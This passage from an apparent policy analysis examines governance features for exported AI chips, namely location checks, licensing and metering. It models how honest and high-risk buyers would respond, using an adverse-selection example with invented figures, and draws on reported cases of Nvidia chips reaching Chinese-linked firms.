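Malaysia is an example of oversight by the buyer's own government. Its trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of advanced American AI chips and 30 days' notice before a shipment (*Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). Under this rule, companies report to the Malaysian government, although the United States pressed for tighter oversight. A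 location check under Malaysian control could extend the same arrangement to chips already in use.

But a neocloud could prefer that the US agency run the check. If BIS did not trust Malaysia's reports, a check run by Malaysia would not speed up approval, and the neocloud would lose the 3 points that faster approval is worth. Its aversion to the location check would rise from −2 to 1, or to slightly below 1 if it minded disclosure to its own government less than disclosure to the US.

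Governments could also divide the operator's powers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that offline licensing could give a verifier "visibility but not veto power". Malaysia might issue the licences and tell Washington which chips had received them, so Washington could notice a suspicious renewal but not prevent it. This would remove most of a foreign government's fear of an American cut-off, but Washington could no longer stop a diverted chip.

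*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares control by several parties to giving each of them a veto. A veto would let Malaysia block uses of the chips that it opposed, but would not let it keep the chips running if Washington refused.

### Is location always the least resisted?

Location verification has the lowest figure for four of the five buyers in the first table, all but the secret site. It is likely to be lowest when the buyer's address is already known, the chips have a network connection, and the buyer believes nobody will use the check to stop them. Many neoclouds and model developers fit this description. The reseller Rudometkin is one of the few people in the market to have said anything similar in public, promising to adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval.

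This ranking is less certain for governments. TechNet argues that if the US merely appeared able to see into a country's infrastructure, it could provoke a backlash, even if no user data left the country. If voters saw the pings as foreign surveillance, the disclosure score for location checks might rise from 3 points to 10, bringing their total to 13, above metering's 9. Metering would presumably become less popular too, but pings might attract more attention because the chips would visibly be answering a foreign server.

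Defence buyers may want location checks but refuse to let foreigners run them. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the proposed EU requirements for the two highest levels include keeping data in Europe. Virkkunen described these requirements as "very strict", particularly for defence. A European defence ministry might therefore pay extra for a signed proof that its supplier's chips are in Europe, as long as only the ministry could read it.

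## Would a minimal feature set keep low-risk buyers on governed chips?

A minimal feature set is meant to burden honest buyers so little that they have no reason to look for ungoverned chips. Most kinds of buyer probably mind a location check least, so the natural candidate is a chip with only that check. How well it would work depends on how many buyers leave and which ones.

### Adverse selection, and how this case differs

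*The Market for "Lemons"*, economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars, gives the standard account of who leaves a market. Suppose the cars in a town are worth between zero and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, but buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. At a price of $8,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than $8,000. These are worth $4,000 on average to their owners and $6,000 to a buyer, so nobody pays $8,000. If the price drops to $6,000, owners withdraw the better cars, and the average remaining car is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price until nobody trades. Economists call this adverse selection, because the terms of the market drive out the participants that the other side most wants.

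Unlike the used cars in Akerlof's model, governed chips have no hidden defect, and their price doesn't depend on how honest the average buyer is. Buyers leave because of a feature, and those with something to hide have more reason to leave. The share of honest buyers in the governed market therefore rises as the market shrinks, whereas the quality of cars in Akerlof's market falls. The problem for the regulator is that the buyers who leave include most of the people it wanted to watch, mixed in with honest companies that disliked the feature.

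As before, a buyer stays if its aversion, *A*, is no greater than *S*, the plain chip's advantage over the best ungoverned alternative.

### A market of 110 buyers

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 low-risk buyers whose *S* is spread evenly from 0 to 20% of the chip's price. Their aversion is 1% of the price for a location check, 6% for offline licensing and 9% for metering. If the chip has only a location check, the buyers whose *S* is below 1% leave. They make up 1/20 of the group, or 5 buyers. Suppose there are also ten high-risk buyers with the same range of *S*, but with aversion 10 points higher whichever features the chip has. Their aversion to the location check is 11%, so on average 5.5 of them leave.

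| Features on the chip | Low-risk buyers who leave (of 100) | High-risk buyers who leave (of 10) | High-risk share of those who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| Licensing | 30 | 8 | 21% |
| Metering | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |
| All three | 80 | 10 | 11% |

The last column shows how likely a company that uses ungoverned chips is to be high-risk. If governed chips have only a location check, the likelihood is about 50%, so inspectors should visit such companies. If governed chips have all three features, it is 11%, compared with 9% for the whole market, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from finding that a company uses ungoverned chips.

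Suspicion could also keep honest buyers from leaving. Suppose that using ungoverned chips brings extra inspections and slower approvals, which cost an honest company 10% of the chip price multiplied by the high-risk share of ungoverned users. With only a location check, this cost would be about 5% of the chip price, far more than the 1% aversion to the check, so none of the five honest buyers who would otherwise leave would do so. With all three features, the cost would be only about 1%, and roughly 74 honest buyers would still leave. A mild feature keeps honest buyers partly because few other honest buyers have left, so high-risk buyers make up a larger share of ungoverned users.

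The example treats buyers as equal in size, although one government programme might own more chips than fifty universities. It also adds the three aversions together. The true total could be lower, because one agency running all three features might need only one set of paperwork, or higher, because a licence is more frightening if the issuer can also read the meter.

The assumption about high-risk buyers matters most. A company that planned to ship its chips to China would hate a location check, but one that planned to keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer would hardly mind. If all ten high-risk buyers were like the second company, their aversion to the check would be 1%, like everyone else's, and on average 9.5 of them would stay on governed chips and pass every check.

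### What happens as ungoverned chips improve?

If *M* is the largest advantage any buyer gets from the governed chip, the share of low-risk buyers who leave is *A* / *M*, capped at 100%. The next table varies *M* and keeps the aversions the same.

| Largest advantage, *M* | Location | Licensing | Metering | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of price | 2.5 leave | 15 leave | 22.5 leave | 40 leave |
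| 20% | 5 | 30 | 45 | 80 |
| 10% | 10 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When *M* is 5%, licensing alone drives out every low-risk buyer, while the location check still keeps 80 of them. A minimal set therefore helps a regulator most when ungoverned chips are nearly as good as governed ones.

Ungoverned chips might instead become good enough that some buyers prefer them. If *S* ranged from −5% to 15%, 25 low-risk buyers would leave even if the governed chip had no governance features. Adding the location check would still drive away only 5 more.

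There is little evidence on how good the alternatives are. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the H20's processing power as roughly comparable to that of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. The H20 has perhaps 15% to 30% of the H100's performance. If a buyer outside China could choose only between an H100 and a Huawei chip of that class at the same price, *S* might be well above 20%, and even all three features together might not drive any buyers away. But this is a rough comparison from 2025. More recently, Reuters reported that Chinese chips had yet to match the H200. Most buyers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's CUDA system, which adds to *S*.

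Governed chips also compete with ungoverned Nvidia chips, which are much closer substitutes than Huawei's. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that companies put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia GPUs up for sale after BIS announced its remote access rule. They included thousands of B300s, a top model, which were apparently meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. A resold B300 performs as well as a new one, and its new owner may never install monitoring software.

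The law makes these chips less attractive to honest buyers than to smugglers. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement covers transfers within Malaysia and the other four countries as well as exports to them. An honest Malaysian neocloud would need permission to buy a used B300 from its neighbour, and would risk its future supply if it bought without permission. If the used chip were 5% cheaper, but the lost warranty were worth 3% and the legal risk 8%, the governed chip would have a 6-point advantage for the honest neocloud. For a buyer who ignored the legal risk, the used chip would have a 2-point advantage.

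Buyers also need to be able to get governed chips. Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping GPU servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and it is unclear whether the halt is temporary. While it lasts, an honest company there cannot show a preference for governed chips, however mild their features are. If it turns to another supplier, the halt would explain the switch, so we would learn very little about how the company views location checks.

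### What a location check misses

A minimal feature set has to serve a stated purpose, and a location check serves only some of officials' purposes for governed chips. *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, 25 November 2026) reported that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that tracks sanctions violations, did the analysis at CBS's request.

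One of the companies is RiCloud AI of San Jose, whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings, according to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation, as Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) notes.

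If RiCloud keeps its chips in San Jose, a location check would correctly place them there but would not reveal any link to Shenzhen. The purchase may also be legal. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. But the requirement applies to destinations outside the United States, so by its terms it does not cover a sale within California. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns exporters that they cannot rely solely on a recipient's physical location, and relying on location pings has the same problem.

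This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The deal is worth nearly 200 times the company's profit last year, which was $609,000. A ping could show whether the servers were in Taiwan or California, but someone would have to investigate the customer to find out why it wanted them.

The other company, Aivres, shows how chips can serve Chinese firms without going to China. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, which the US government blacklisted in March 2023, but Aivres is not on the blacklist. Between April 2024 and February 2026 it exported about $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia. Kommersant names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani in Malaysia, which provide cloud services to Chinese companies including Alibaba. As long as the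 computers stayed in Malaysia, a location check would not have flagged them.

BIS's new rule is aimed at this kind of rental, which McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes as a loophole. The rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes 16,000 units, so the threshold is about

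12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

BIS counts linked data centres together, and the rule also applies if an operator changes its customers after the chips arrive. Signing a new tenant could therefore mean that a neocloud needs a licence, even if no chips move. A regulator would have to know who the tenants are, who owns them and how much computing power they use, none of which a location check shows.

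| Purpose | Is a location check enough? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips that have moved to China | Mostly, for chips that answer pings | Inspectors to look into chips that stop answering |
| Limiting remote rental by Chinese companies | No | Customer records, perhaps with a total of operations |
| Controlling purchases by Chinese-owned companies | No | Ownership checks before the sale |
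| Preventing large training runs | No | A meter, or a limit on connections between chips |

The most useful additions for remote rental and ownership are records about companies, which no chip contains. A government could keep the chip's own features to a minimum and collect these records from sellers and cloud companies, but buyers might still find this burdensome. A neocloud might be willing to answer pings but object to handing over its customer list, and it would consider both when deciding whether to stay on governed chips.

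CNAS describes a feature that is meant to prevent large training runs and would reveal less than workload metering. The chip would allow fast communication with only a certain number of other chips, which makes it hard to train a frontier model on a large cluster. A hospital that ran small models might never notice the limit, while a model developer would find the chip nearly useless. But the exporter could update the limit later, so the hospital would also have to consider future limits.

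Location checks remain useful for catching ordinary smuggling because pings are good at detecting chips that physically leave for China. The CBS investigation also covered Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a California businessman whom prosecutors recently indicted for allegedly smuggling GPUs to China. But neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's requirement covers chips inside the United States, so a smuggler who buys in California could start with chips that nobody is checking.

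### Will a small set stay small?

The same example can put a figure on the fear of later additions. Suppose a low-risk buyer thinks there is a probability *q* that the regulator will add both licensing and metering soon after the purchase. Its aversion to a chip that now has only a location check is then

*A* = 1 + *q* × (6 + 9) = 1 + 15*q*

as a percentage of the price. If *q* is 20%, *A* is 4%, and the location check loses 20 of the 100 low-risk buyers instead of 5. If *q* is one third, the chip is as unpopular as one that already needs a licence.

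In this example, a credible promise keeps more buyers than a gentler check. With *q* at 20%, making the location check painless would lower aversion from 4% to 3% and keep 5 more buyers. Reducing *q* to 5% instead would lower aversion to 1.75% and keep about 11 more.

Buyers have some reason to expect a minimal feature set to grow. CNAS argues that export controls must steadily grow in scope to achieve their purpose, because improvements in chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware developers need to build a model with a given dangerous capability. A buyer who accepts that argument should expect a feature set designed for today's models to become inadequate during the chip's life.

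Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the clearest recent example of buyers' obligations growing. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) described an optional service that customers would install themselves. Less than a year later, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status, which may have been an intermediate step. But Nvidia announced no new power over the chip when it made the tool compulsory. The episode is therefore good evidence that an optional feature can quickly become a condition of supply, but weaker evidence that a location check will turn into a licence.

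Buying early doesn't necessarily protect a customer either. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, argued that a standard firmware update could in principle let Nvidia locate GPUs it has already exported. That would appeal to a government looking for smuggled chips, but it also means that an owner who accepts ordinary updates cannot be sure that a chip sold without location verification won't gain it later.

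Congress could limit by law the expansion of required features. The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act leaves Commerce free to demand a shutdown feature under its other powers, so an effective ban would have to forbid Commerce from requiring one under any law. Congress could also protect chips already sold, so that a neocloud that bought a chip with a location check in 2027 would never have to accept further features on that chip. CNAS's proposal to exempt chips with agreed features from new restrictions is similar, but it protects buyers from new export rules and doesn't explicitly protect them from new features.

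A later Congress could still repeal the bar, though a statute would be much harder to reverse than agency guidance. Recent American chip policy gives foreign buyers little reason to assume stability. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it. BIS's guidance of May 2026 said only that, "until further notice", it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

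Engineers could prevent some changes through the chip's design instead of by law. The circuit that answers pings could run a program in read-only memory and have no connection to the parts that control the chip's power, speed or data. No update could then turn this circuit into a kill switch or a meter. But nobody could fix flaws in the circuit either. If researchers found a way to forge its replies, every chip already sold would stay vulnerable, which is one reason CNAS counts regular updates as an advantage.

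A compromise would be to require both the chipmaker and the owner to sign each update. The owner could then accept a repair but refuse a new function, and the regulator could treat a chip without the latest repair as unverified. The chipmaker could still pressure the owner by refusing to sell it more chips.

Freezing the location circuit also doesn't freeze the rest of the chip. A suspicious buyer could accept that the circuit is harmless and still worry about the surrounding firmware, which they cannot inspect. To remove that worry, the chipmaker would have to restrict its own ability to update the main firmware, which would seriously hinder bug fixes.

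Open code helps a buyer notice expansion of the feature set but doesn't prevent it. The buyer can compare each version of the Fleet Intelligence agent with the last one to see whether it sends anything new, but can't see as easily what Nvidia does with the data. When Nvidia released the service, it said it would gather anonymous fault data across its customers' machines to help build models that predict failures. Most operators would probably welcome that use, but Nvidia could also start a less welcome one without changing the public code.

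An independent operator could limit new uses of the data. CSET wants a third party to run the location servers, and a contract could let that party disclose only whether each chip is in a permitted country. If the operator then deleted the timings, nobody could later search them for patterns. This protection depends on the operator's independence, and the operator has no control over the chipmaker's firmware.

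These measures work better in combination. The most persuasive package for a foreign neocloud would probably be a fixed location circuit, a legal guarantee for chips already sold, and an operator outside both Nvidia and the US government. No chipmaker has offered this package, so there is no evidence of how much it would reduce buyers' fears.

### One set for everyone, or stronger features for riskier buyers?

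A government could require only a location check from most buyers and all three features from those it considers risky, instead of one minimal set for everyone. Suppose its screening flags 8 of the 10 high-risk buyers and 10 of the 100 low-risk ones. Of the low-risk buyers, 8 of the 10 flagged (80%) and 4.5 of the 90 not flagged (5%) leave. The next table again assumes that nobody fears later additions.

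| Policy | Low-risk buyers who leave | High-risk buyers who leave | High-risk buyers who stay with only a location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check for everyone | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| All three features for everyone | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Tiers, with perfect screening | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Tiers, with the screening described | 12.5 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

Tiers do fairly well here. They lose 7.5 more honest buyers than a location check for everyone would, but they leave fewer than one high-risk buyer using governed chips with only a location check. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the high-risk buyers do next. The government has slowed them down if they have to use much weaker chips, but if they buy resold B300s, they lose very little and the government no longer knows where they are.

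The results also depend on how well officials can sort buyers by risk, and the CBS findings are discouraging. Nvidia accepted RiCloud as a partner within weeks, although its Chinese parent is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* reported that another partner works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. If screening caught only half the high-risk buyers and wrongly flagged 20 honest ones, 20 honest buyers would leave, and 2.25 high-risk buyers would stay with only a location check.

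Sorting by country is easier, but it puts honest companies in the risky group because of their address, as the reseller Rudometkin complained to Martin. Sorting by ownership is more accurate, though it takes longer and requires more disclosure.

Tiers also create a manufacturing problem. If a chipmaker makes two versions of each chip, smugglers will look for honest buyers willing to resell the version with fewer features. If it puts licensing and metering circuits in every chip and switches them on only for risky buyers, honest buyers will know the circuits are there. Suppose that knowledge keeps *q* at 20%, while a single version without the circuits would lower it to 5%. With the screening described above, the tiered scheme would lose 26 honest buyers, compared with about 9 if everyone had the simpler chip. The dormant circuits would then cancel much of the advantage of switching on so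 few features for most buyers.

A government can avoid this by setting stricter terms of sale for risky buyers and keeping the chip the same for everyone. The rules for selling the H200 to China already work roughly this way. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have a third party test the chips there, and provide safeguards for customer identity and remote access. None of these conditions requires the chip to contain a licence lock or a meter, but they can fail because they depend on what the buyer says about its customers.

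Offering faster approval to any buyer that accepted detailed metering could separate low-risk buyers from high-risk ones. There is a similar offer in the validated end-user programme, which BIS opened to data centres in October 2024. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, data centres could meet strict security requirements once and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In the example, metering costs low-risk buyers 9% of the price and high-risk buyers 19%, so if faster approval were worth 12% to everyone, only the low-risk buyers would accept.

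Refusing the offer would not prove that a buyer was dangerous. A small AI developer with a valuable training method might dislike metering as much as a smuggler does, and also refuse. A smuggler might also value approval at far more than 12%, because it has few other ways to get chips. If officials treated every refusal as a warning sign, they would push a developer that was protecting its trade secrets towards ungoverned chips. They could reduce this risk by keeping the slower route open to anyone who accepts a location check and passes an ownership review.
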